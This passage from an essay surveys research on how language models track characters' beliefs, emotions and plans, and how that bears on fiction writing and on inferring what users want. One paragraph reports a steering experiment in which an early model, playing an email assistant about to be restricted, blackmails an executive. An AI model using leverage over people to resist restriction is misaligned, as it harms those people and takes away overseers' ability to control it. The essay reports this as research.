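4. People look for things where they believe them to be, so he will look in the crate.

A model can reach the same answer by naming whichever container the story mentions first, without using any information about Liam. A subtler shortcut is to name the container that held the radish when Liam left. Small changes to the story make these methods give different answers.

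| Version of the story | Right answer | First container mentioned | Container when Liam left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen moves the radish after Liam leaves | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| Owen moves it before Liam leaves | Bottle | Crate | Bottle |
| Owen moves it after Liam leaves, and Jackson phones to tell him | Bottle | Crate | Crate |

All three methods would get full marks on a test that contained only stories of the first kind. The cleverer shortcut fails only when Liam learns about the move in some other way, as in the third version. A model relying on patterns from other stories could easily have learned this shortcut. Like the third version, Ullman's transparent bag gives the character another way of finding out.

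### New stories and famous novels

To rule out memorised answers, Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built StorySim, a program that generates new stories. It fixes a few events, such as two characters meeting and one of them later moving on unseen, and fills in the rest at random, so that the right answer is always known. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 got every question right on the Sally-Anne test, the best-known version of the misplaced-object task. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%, so familiarity with the test probably explains part of their perfect scores. Twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96% on StorySim's stories.

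Getachew and Saparov also tried to separate keeping track of minds from keeping track of events. Models read stories of 100 events each and answered questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" They also answered a version that doesn't mention beliefs: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go? Both questions have the same answer. Every model tested, including GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did far better on the second. On the belief question, the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4, a model about three years older, differed by only nine percentage points.

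However, the question about events tells the model which moment to search for, while the question about beliefs leaves the model to work out which moment matters. Working that out is arguably the theory-of-mind part of the task, but it also makes the search harder. A fairer comparison would include an equally indirect question that has nothing to do with minds.

Getachew and Saparov examined the errors made by GPT-4, R1 and o3-mini, all now old models. The models often gave no answer, either because they said they lacked information or because they ran out of space while reasoning. When they named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the characters first met. A child who fails the chocolate test makes a different mistake, naming the place where the chocolate really is. The difference suggests that the models sometimes relied on a conspicuous event in the story instead of the facts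 or the character's beliefs.

The opposite approach is to use stories that models certainly know. For *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,035 questions about what characters in 20 classic novels believe, intend, feel and want, based on notes that readers had left in reading apps. They tested people and models on a sample of 150 questions, each with four possible answers, using a shorter and a longer excerpt. With the longer excerpt, people who had read the book got 62% right, people who had not read it got 49%, OpenAI's o1 got 43% and GPT-4o got 42%. People did better with the longer excerpt than with the shorter one, but the two models did worse.

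This is odd, because both models had presumably read the novels and much criticism of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models answered partly from memory, in which case a longer excerpt would add little. But 150 questions are too few to show that the models were worse than people who hadn't read the books. If people who know the novel agree with the official answer only 62% of the time, some of those answers must be matters of interpretation. GPT-5.4 has since scored 65% on a set of 201 of the questions, but this score can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

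### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Fiction writers rarely need to state what a character believes, but they do need to make the character act on it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories to test separately whether models can infer what a character knows and whether they can apply that to the character's actions. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models are asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would get half the answers right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models tested.

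| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Nearly all the larger models correctly answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it, or judged her unreasonable for paying. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When asked to reason step by step, it wrote several sentences about the danger of snakes and gave the same answer, without mentioning that the neighbour could see only the toolbox.

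The figures in the first column may overstate the models' ability. Every main character in *SimpleToM* is unaware of the crucial fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 92% on it, higher than OpenAI's o3-mini. The third question is also flawed, because a model might call the purchase unreasonable just because mouldy crisps are a bad thing to buy. The second question has the fewest flaws, and GPT-5's score of 64% on it is poor for stories this simple.

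*DialToM* (2026) found a similar gap in dialogues. All 14 models tested were better at inferring a state of mind than at forecasting how the conversation would develop from it. The gap was much narrower for Gemini 3 Pro than for the other capable models, so it may be shrinking in newer models.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest test of this kind for recent models. The title refers to research on whether apes can tell what others know, but no chimpanzees took part in this study. In one of the test's 500 items, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls, but Rufus doesn't bring the stick back. The model must predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911.

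In one test item, Mark can't see the stranger, so he will look for his dog. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 69% of the items correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 92%, but that figure comes from only two people answering 50 questions.

A model trained on thousands of stories may make these mistakes because it is predicting where the story is heading instead of what Mark would do at this moment. An author doesn't usually put a bleeding stranger in the bushes unless somebody is going to find him. The model would then be substituting the author's goal for the character's own reasons for acting, much as a planner without character intentions had Aladdin fetch a lamp that nobody had asked for. That would still be a serious fault in a writer, because whatever leads Mark to the stranger has to make sense to Mark.

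### Saying what a character doesn't know

Models do much better with reminders of what characters know. When Yang and colleagues told models to pay attention to this, accuracy on the next-action test rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about Mary's awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged behaviour correctly only 42% of the time.

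Yang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models don't understand how people's actions depend on what they know. I read it more favourably, because a one-line reminder can't teach a model how knowledge affects action. The models that improved must already have had much of that ability and not used it. But in both tests the right answer is always what an ignorant character would do, so a reminder to think about ignorance also points towards the right option.

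The experiments in *PICTURE* avoid this problem by including stories in which the character does know the facts. Earlier methods had a model delete every event the character didn't know about, then answer from what was left. This often went wrong. Given the radish story, GPT-3.5 deleted everything except Liam's arrival and departure, and answered "bottle" because the crate was no longer in the story. Jeon and Lee instead had the model keep the whole story and write out what the character knows and doesn't know before answering, for example that Liam doesn't know about the move.

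On false-belief questions, this method beat existing prompting methods by 7.3% on average. GPT-4o improved most on FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin. It answered 53% of the false-belief questions correctly with a plain prompt, 77% when asked to think step by step and 92% with the new method. Its score on all the FANToM questions, including those where the character's belief is true, rose from 65% to 87%, so the improvement didn't come simply from treating every character as ignorant. In a preliminary study, Jeon and Lee added the words "does not know that" to the story itself, before each event that the character had missed. This also improved answers about false beliefs and didn't worsen answers about true ones.

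The models in these experiments were small or are now old, and stronger ones may gain less. But the method is easy to apply to writing. The table for the steward's story records that the niece does not know the ledger exists. A model that writes this in its notes before drafting her farewell has the fact in its context when it writes her words. Without the note, the ledger is the most prominent thing in the text so far.

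### From reading stories to writing them

A writer also has to notice such mistakes in a draft. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 stories averaging about 600 words. They rewrote one event in half of the stories so that a character acted on information they couldn't have. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted 68% of the stories correctly, compared with 76% for people.

The other models each erred mostly in one direction. GPT-5.4 accepted 93% of the sound stories but caught only 27% of the flawed ones, so it would probably miss the problem with the niece's remark about the ledger. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the flawed stories but accepted only 28% of the sound ones, so it would flag the remark along with much that was fine. Highlighting the suspicious event and the source of the knowledge the character shouldn't have helped somewhat. Most models improved much more when the researchers also told them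 to check what the character could know.

In an earlier study, *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models could detect plot holes in general. To create the plot holes, they had a model rewrite each story as though a fact from its first act were false, then joined the original first act to the rest of the rewritten version. People checked that the result contained a contradiction. Of the models tested, all of which are now out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human accuracy of 76% on stories averaging 731 words. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, most models did little better than chance, and the best, o1, got 61%.

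Models sometimes wrongly reported a plot hole when a character was only bluffing or being deceptively nice. A reader who made this mistake about the steward would object that a man who wants the niece gone shouldn't offer to carry her trunk, though a competent schemer would do just that.

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check on its verdicts, to look for plot holes in model-written stories. It flagged 14% of the original fairy tales but 27% to 53% of modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. For summaries, the figure rose from 31% to at least 45%. In one summary, a dragon that is asleep for a year chases a prince, because the model left out the part where the prince's brothers wake the dragon. In a modern retelling, nobody is surprised by a talking horse.

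The detector was wrong about a quarter of the time, so these percentages need correcting. If the 14% of originals that it flagged were all false alarms, its overall accuracy of 74% implies that it found about 62% of the real holes. The true share *h* of flawed retellings then satisfies

0.62*h* + 0.14(1 − *h*) = flagged share,

which gives about 27% for the best model and 81% for the worst. This assumes that holes in the retellings are as easy to find as the planted ones, which nobody has checked. It also says nothing about how often models introduce holes when they invent a plot, because a retelling has to fit events from one world into another.

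Short tests will miss many contradictions. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), models told stories in 20 steps, and in stories by the most capable group, 56% of first contradictions came after step 10. *Lost in Stories* (2026) looks for inconsistencies in stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, which is closer to the length of real fiction. Its examples include a man who went to the cinema yesterday and a doctor who measures blood pressure with a stethoscope.

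Most of these failures to keep facts straight have nothing to do with what a character believes. There still seems to be no figure for how often characters in a model's own stories act on something they can't know, which would be the most relevant measure. Test scores are a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues built every item around a fact that would tempt a careless reader, whereas most lines in a story give the writer no chance to reveal a secret. A model that fails a third of the items might therefore make the mistake in only a few scenes. But the mistake could also be more common in stories than in tests, because a writer isn't given two actions to choose from, one of them right, and a plot about a forged letter is full of tempting facts.

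### Whether a child's test suits a model

Psychologists designed false-belief tests for children who had never heard of them. When a child passes, psychologists infer theory of mind because a young child has few other ways of getting the answer. A language model's training data may include the test, its many variants and papers explaining the right answer. The model also has the whole story in its input when it answers, so it doesn't need to remember where an object was.

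The same success may also rest on different abilities. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that mid-sized models rely partly on a general way of detecting mismatches that works equally well for out-of-date photographs. A general ability can be enough to answer correctly, but a model's pass on one kind of false belief then gives less assurance about the rest of its theory of mind than a child's pass would.

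Failures can also be misleading. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that some models did much better on a test of nested beliefs when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so part of their trouble had come from the format. (Yang and colleagues found no such effect on their own test.) *To Think or Not To Think* also found that models trained to reason at length generally did no better than ordinary ones, and that forcing some of them to reason for longer made them worse. Yet in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models were close to perfect on the "strange stories", in which characters lie, joke or bluff. One of their rare errors was to merge what two characters knew, the same mistake that would put the ledger into the niece's farewell.

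Because results depend so much on the test, it helps to have one that doesn't ask about beliefs. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a game in which both must pick the same word from a list without communicating. Each copy has a profession. Suppose one is a gardener, the other is a chef, and the words are "spade", "saucepan", "herbs" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the gardener knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, the gardener should choose "saucepan", because the chef has no reason to think of gardens. If neither knows anything about the other, both should ignore their professions and pick "house".

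Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models made it in only 20–30% of games in the second, usually because the better-informed player did not account for its partner's lack of information. In the third, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Gemini was the only full-sized frontier model in the study, and it had generated the game's scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

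OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are best read as a minimum for the leading models of late 2026. Those models can almost certainly say what a character in a short story believes when asked. The weakness that lasted longest was failing to use that knowledge without being asked, and GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, still had it. This weakness matters more for fiction than for most tests, because someone who asks for a story about a forged letter doesn't remind the model that the niece has never heard of the ledger.

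## What has been found inside models about characters' beliefs and feelings

A model that lets the niece mention the ledger may have lost track of what she knows, or it may have had the information and failed to use it. The text is the same either way. A correct line is just as ambiguous, because the model may have based it on her belief or imitated similar scenes. To try to tell these explanations apart, researchers examine a model's internal activity while it reads or writes.

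### Reading a belief and changing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a list of thousands of numbers, which every layer updates. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The niece put down the letter and", the numbers at "and" can therefore carry information about the whole scene.

One method, probing, trains a very simple program to recover a fact from these numbers. For the niece it would go like this:

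1. Write several hundred short stories, in half of which she believes the letter.
2. Run each story through the model and record the numbers at the last token.
3. Find a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the numbers high when she believes the letter and low when she doesn't.
4. Check the weights on stories that played no part in finding them.

If the probe does much better than chance, the activity carries information about her belief, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a listener can often tell from an accent where somebody grew up, though the speaker isn't using that fact to choose the next word. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the belief, such as tears.

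Only the other method, intervention, can show that a model uses this information. Researchers change the model's internal activity and let it continue writing. They can push the activity in the direction the probe found or replace it with activity recorded from a different story. If the niece now packs when she would otherwise have stayed, the altered activity affects what the model writes. Any large enough disruption will change the text, so in a good experiment researchers predict the change in advance and compare it with the effect of a random push of the same size.

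### Noor's milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher's contents, then trained probes on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

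Many attention heads carried information about the truth. Most were useless for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

Pushing the activity towards "Noor believes this and it is false" made a real difference to the model's answers, but pushing it towards just "Noor believes this" did not. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about beliefs for Mistral and another small model. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

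| Model | False belief | True belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 95 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, pushed | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, pushed | 74 | 63 | 38 |

A push that only made the model treat every character as ignorant would raise the scores in the first column and lower those in the second. That is roughly what happened to DeepSeek, whose score for both versions hardly changed, while Mistral's nearly doubled. Since the push was the same for both versions, it can't have supplied the information about which one Mistral was reading. The model must already have had that information and used it poorly.

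### Bob, Carla and two drinks

Zhu and colleagues didn't explain how a model works out who believes what. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In their story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. Asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

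1. While reading, it labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee" it stores the labels of the character and container that belong with it, next to the drink's own label.
3. When the question names Carla and her container, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt.
4. It searches the earlier tokens for matching labels, finds them at "coffee", and brings back the label "second drink".
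5. It uses that label in another search, which brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. The model carries forward a reference to a piece of information and later uses it to retrieve the information itself, much as a guest uses a numbered cloakroom ticket to collect a coat.

Their best evidence comes from copying activity from one story into another. In the second story Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. If that activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the ticket, "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. When they copied the activity between layers 34 and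 52, the model consistently answered "beer". After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

Surface copying doesn't easily explain this, since neither story makes "beer" a natural answer. The model was following a general procedure that works for any names and any drinks. The pattern view has to allow for such procedures if it is to explain how models handle plots nobody has written before.

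So far, Carla has been right about her own container, so the same two searches would also answer a question about what it really holds. Belief matters only once the story specifies who can see whom. If Carla can't see Bob, the right answer about what she believes his container holds is "unknown". If a sentence says that she *can* see him, the model gives that sentence its own label and uses it at later tokens to fetch information about what he did. The researchers tested this on a story where she couldn't see him. When they replaced the model's activity on the sentence about visibility with activity from a story where she could, in the right layers, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less sure what this third search retrieves, but it is probably Bob's label.

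The researchers found the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5-14B, and on stories like Noor's. But the prompts stated outright who could observe whom and told the model to answer "unknown" where a character was unaware. A novelist doesn't tell readers outright that the niece cannot observe the ledger, and has to infer what she knows from where she has been and what people have said to her. The main experiments also used only stories that the model already answered questions about correctly, so they explain only its correct answers.

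### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues found general mismatch detection, which is a reason to doubt that any of these mechanisms are specific to minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the truck's owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. A third task replaces the story with a few lines of Python that copy a list and then change the original.

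In Qwen2.5-14B, mostly the same attention heads detected that Alice's belief, the photograph or the copied list was out of date. A largely separate group in later layers then retrieved the answer. The researchers measured how the activity of 22 mismatch-detecting heads differed between outdated and current photographs, and added that difference while the model answered questions about Alice. This shifted the answers slightly more than adding the equivalent difference from stories about beliefs. The difference from Python code had about three-quarters of the effect. When the model answered questions about code, the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the difference from code itself.

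In these stories the outdated location always comes first, as the crate did in the radish story, so the heads might have been responding to position in the text rather than to the mismatch. The Python tasks could distinguish the two, and in those tasks the heads tracked whether the copy was out of date, not where the answer appeared.

People may process false beliefs differently from the model. Brain scans show a region near the back of the right side of the head responding more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is. For a writer, a general mismatch detector may be enough to keep the ledger out of the niece's farewell. It won't explain why she leaves, because it detects only that her beliefs are out of date, as a photograph of the estate might be, and not her pride. Sahin and colleagues did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about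 beliefs, and they leave open whether other parts of the model deal specifically with minds.

Some evidence also suggests when such mechanisms form. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that located "belief heads" in Pythia, a family of small models trained only to predict text. Some heads handle personal beliefs and others handle beliefs attributed to somebody else. Disabling the heads confirmed their roles, and they developed during training alongside the abilities they support. This fits the argument that prediction rewards tracking beliefs, at least where the text states the beliefs explicitly, and it means that post-training isn't needed to produce the heads.

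### Whose feeling is it?

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or about 205,000 in all. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activity across the stories for that emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then filtered out patterns common in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, such as "desperate".

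These directions also responded to the matching emotions in unrelated documents, and adding one to the model's internal activity made it write in keeping with that emotion. Because the model wrote the stories, the directions show how it portrays emotions, which may differ from how people feel them.

A direction such as "afraid" is active when that emotion matters most for the words about to come, rather than for as long as a character is afraid. The emotion need not belong to the person speaking. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams activated the "terrified" direction, although the user was as cheerful as before.

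In dialogues, the model used one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Both sets also worked for characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so neither was specific to the user or the assistant. In the conversation between the steward and the niece, the model would presumably represent his fear with the first set while he talks and with the second while she replies.

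The model can still tell the characters' feelings apart. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people had different emotions, and then mentioned both people again. At each new mention, that person's emotion became active in the later layers while the other's stayed low. The model seems to look up a feeling when needed, much as it looks up Carla's coffee. This is a good way to write a character, since a novelist doesn't have to think about the steward's fear in every sentence about the garden. But the passages were only a few sentences long, so they don't show how well this works across chapters.

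Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state, using dialogues that included characters who hid what they felt. Their probe identified the hidden emotion correctly 76% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing among the 15 options. But in ordinary documents, it responded most to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that it has detected a lasting emotional state.

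One of their interventions changed what a character did as well as how it sounded. An early version of the model played an email assistant that discovers an affair involving the executive who is about to restrict it. Pushing towards "desperate" made it blackmail him more often, and pushing towards "calm" made it do so less. So an emotion can work like a motive inside the model, at least for the character that it plays itself. (The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.)

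### A rhyme chosen in advance

Characters' motives also depend on what happens later in the story. If a letter is to make a character leave in chapter five, someone needs a reason to write it in chapter four. The best evidence that models prepare for later text comes from how they write rhyming couplets.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern for "rabbit" was already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed it, the model steered towards "habit" instead. They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 other poems. The model ended the line on the inserted word 70% of the time, and changed the rest of the line to lead up to it.

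In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that evidence of planning must show that a plan causes both the later word and the model's preparation for that word. Predicting the later word from the model's activity is not enough, because a probe could also predict much of the future output of a program that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that program plans nothing.

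Researchers found very short-range planning in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model already represented "accountant", which made it write "an" instead of "a". The model did worse with couplets. Replacing the rhyming sound at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had.

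Other studies of couplets disagree about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the rhyme at the line break in larger models, and less sign of it in smaller ones. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small models on 8,640 lines and found that changing their internal activity at the line break never redirected the rhyme, while the same change just before the rhyming word did. Those models apparently picked the rhyme only when they reached that word. Model size probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the ranges of model sizes overlap.

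Riedl and Young's planner also worked backwards from its ending, but it had to find a reason for every deliberate act by a character. A model planning to end on the word "rabbit" needs only a sentence of about eight words that can end with it.

### Inside a model that is writing a story

Most of this research studies models as they read a few sentences. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models as they wrote complete stories. They told four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the surrounding world. The researchers then trained probes to predict the types of upcoming events from the writing model's activity at the end of the current one.

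For at least the next four events, the probes predicted the type of event better than a baseline based only on how common each type was. But a program given only the text so far did about as well as the probes for every event after the next one, so their success needn't mean the model had planned the plot. Anyone who has read a story full of quarrels can guess that more are coming. The model's internal activity gave clearly better predictions than the text only for the next event, and a program that made better use of the text might close even that gap.

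Jung and colleagues also tried pushing two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships. In OLMo, at one of the stronger settings, pushing towards these events raised their share by 17 percentage points and pushing away lowered it by 24. Neither push worked as intended in Gemma, although the probes had predicted such events better there than in any other model.

The three types of event are also far too broad to amount to a plot. The forged letter, the niece's departure and a wedding would all count as the same type, changes between characters. A model could be on course to write an event of that type without anything determining who does what to whom, let alone why.

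In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) identified patterns in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active the more story-like a text was. About a third of these were most closely linked to agency, the presence of somebody who acts and has experiences. When the researchers switched those off, the average agency rating of the model's stories fell by 2.4 points from about 4 out of 5. Events were also ordered less well, and this decline was larger than when the researchers switched off the patterns most closely linked to events. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the altered model gave repair instructions instead.

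For this model, then, a text is a story largely because somebody in it acts. But the method is crude. Many of the patterns seemed to respond to punctuation, and none represented a particular character's reasons.

An earlier study, described by Jung and colleagues, came closer to examining motives. It used probes on a model's internal activity during a prompt to predict which choice a character would make in the story that followed. Hanna and Ameisen object that this doesn't demonstrate planning. A prompt about a timid knight makes it likely that he will run away, whether or not the model has planned this in advance.

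Anthropic found a rhyme that a model had planned, replaced it, and saw the model change the words leading up to it. No study seems to have done the same with a plot, for example by finding a planned betrayal, replacing it with a rescue and checking whether the earlier scenes change to suit. No study seems to have tracked a character's belief through a long story as a model made it up, either. The belief experiments used short, template-like stories, mostly with two characters and two possible answers.

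The steward's story would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could look for the pattern inside the model that represents the niece's ignorance of the ledger, let the model write up to her farewell, and then reverse the pattern. If she then mentions the ledger or refuses to leave, the model was using that representation to write her. If she mentions the ledger while the pattern is still intact, the model wrote the line despite representing her ignorance.

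## From invented characters to what a real person wants

A novelist can't be wrong about how the niece feels or how she shows it, because the novelist invented both. But suppose a real heir types to an assistant, "Help me write to my uncle, I'm moving out." She may want to protest, to leave gracefully, or to find out whether his letter is genuine. Her intention existed before the assistant read her message, so the assistant can be wrong about it.

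### Inventing a mind and recovering one

Writing a character and working out what a real person wants use the same knowledge of people in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of angry people write curt messages, and so do 20% of people who are just busy. A novelist with an angry character can have her write a curt note, and readers will believe she is angry. Someone who receives a curt message from a stranger has a harder job, because the sender may just be busy. If one sender in ten is angry and the rest are busy, then out of 100 senders, 6 are angry and curt, and 18 are busy and curt. The chance that this sender is angry is 6 in 24, or 25%.

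So a sign that portrays anger well in fiction can be poor evidence of anger in a real person. A listener has to know how common each state of mind is and what else could have produced the same words, while a novelist can ignore both. Fiction may even teach that such signs are meaningful more often than they are. A curt note in a novel nearly always matters, because the author has left out the ones that don't. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models learn from fiction to read too much into such signs.

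Skill with fictional characters may help language models more than novelists in working out what real people want. Models learned fiction by predicting it, so in a sense they have practised inferring intentions from text all along. But a user in a hurry leaves out more than an author does, so the user's intentions may be harder to infer.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found some evidence of a link between language models' theory of mind and their pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models that did well on tests of one tended to do well on tests of the other, and neither model size nor fine-tuning fully explained the correlation. We would expect this if the two skills share some mechanisms. However, both sets of tests use prepared examples with known answers, so the link might not hold with live users.

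### When better scores on stories don't help

No study seems to have measured both how well the same models write fiction and how well they infer what users want. The closest is a study of reading rather than writing, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used four methods that raise models' scores on story-based theory-of-mind tests. Two were prompts that told the model either to think ahead and reflect or to take the other person's perspective, and two were forms of extra training. The researchers applied the methods to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, although one of the training methods wasn't available for GPT-4o. After checking that scores on the story tests rose, they put the altered models into conversations.

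No method produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving a maths problem, editing a document or writing code with a simulated user. On one set of such problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without any of the methods and 83.4% with the best one. The methods did help GPT-4o in conversations about emotional troubles, where its average rating for one set rose from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of extra training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

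The researchers also had 100 people talk to the different versions and rank their replies. People ranked the altered versions first slightly more often, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

This counts against assuming that a model which improves on stories will understand its users better. It is weaker evidence that the underlying ability is useless. Someone stuck on a physics problem mostly needs correct physics, so inferring their thoughts may have added little. The methods may also have taught the models to handle a type of test question without improving much else, and both models are old. Still, a high score on stories like those Getachew and Saparov generate can't replace a test with users.

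Training aimed at users does better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, found a way to turn invention into practice at recovery:

1. A simulator invents a user with a background, goals, beliefs and a mood, and updates these as the conversation goes on.
2. The simulator writes the user's messages from this hidden state.
3. A teacher model, which can see the hidden state, writes a well-informed reply to each message.
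4. A student model learns to produce the teacher's replies from the conversation alone.

The student sees only the user's words and has to write a reply that fits the user's hidden mental state. After this training, three small open models followed users' stated preferences 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points more often on one test. Two of the three also improved at predicting what story characters would believe and do, while the third got worse on one of the two benchmarks. These results compare each model with itself before training, so we can't tell how much the teacher's access to the hidden state contributed. The simulator also made up the users, so their messages probably match their mental states more neatly than real people's do. Wang and colleagues say that the hidden states are control settings and don't measure anybody's mind.

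Other researchers have the model write down its picture of the user. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that an assistant keep several competing explanations of what a user believes and wants, and revise them as evidence comes in. This suits the curt message, since the assistant can keep both "angry" and "busy" as explanations until the next message arrives. *UserHarness* (2026) has a model reconstruct what a person has observed, what they therefore believe, and how this explains their actions. It reports large gains on theory-of-mind questions, but gains of that kind didn't carry over in Gong and colleagues' work.

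### Charging the customer twice

Requests for software are a stricter test, because researchers can run the result and see whether it does what the person needed. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at 100 real exchanges between people and coding agents, models that edit files and run programs for a user. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from the project itself.

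Their main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly as told will charge people twice. The owner never asked for one charge per order, and wouldn't have thought it needed saying.

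The researchers built 64 tasks like this. Each has five requirements, and the owner's request covers at most two. An agent can discover the rest by reading the code, checking the records or running things. After each failed attempt, a simulated owner complains about one consequence, such as a double charge. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of tasks in which each model met all five requirements.

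| Model | Complete request | Incomplete request, first attempt | Incomplete request, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |

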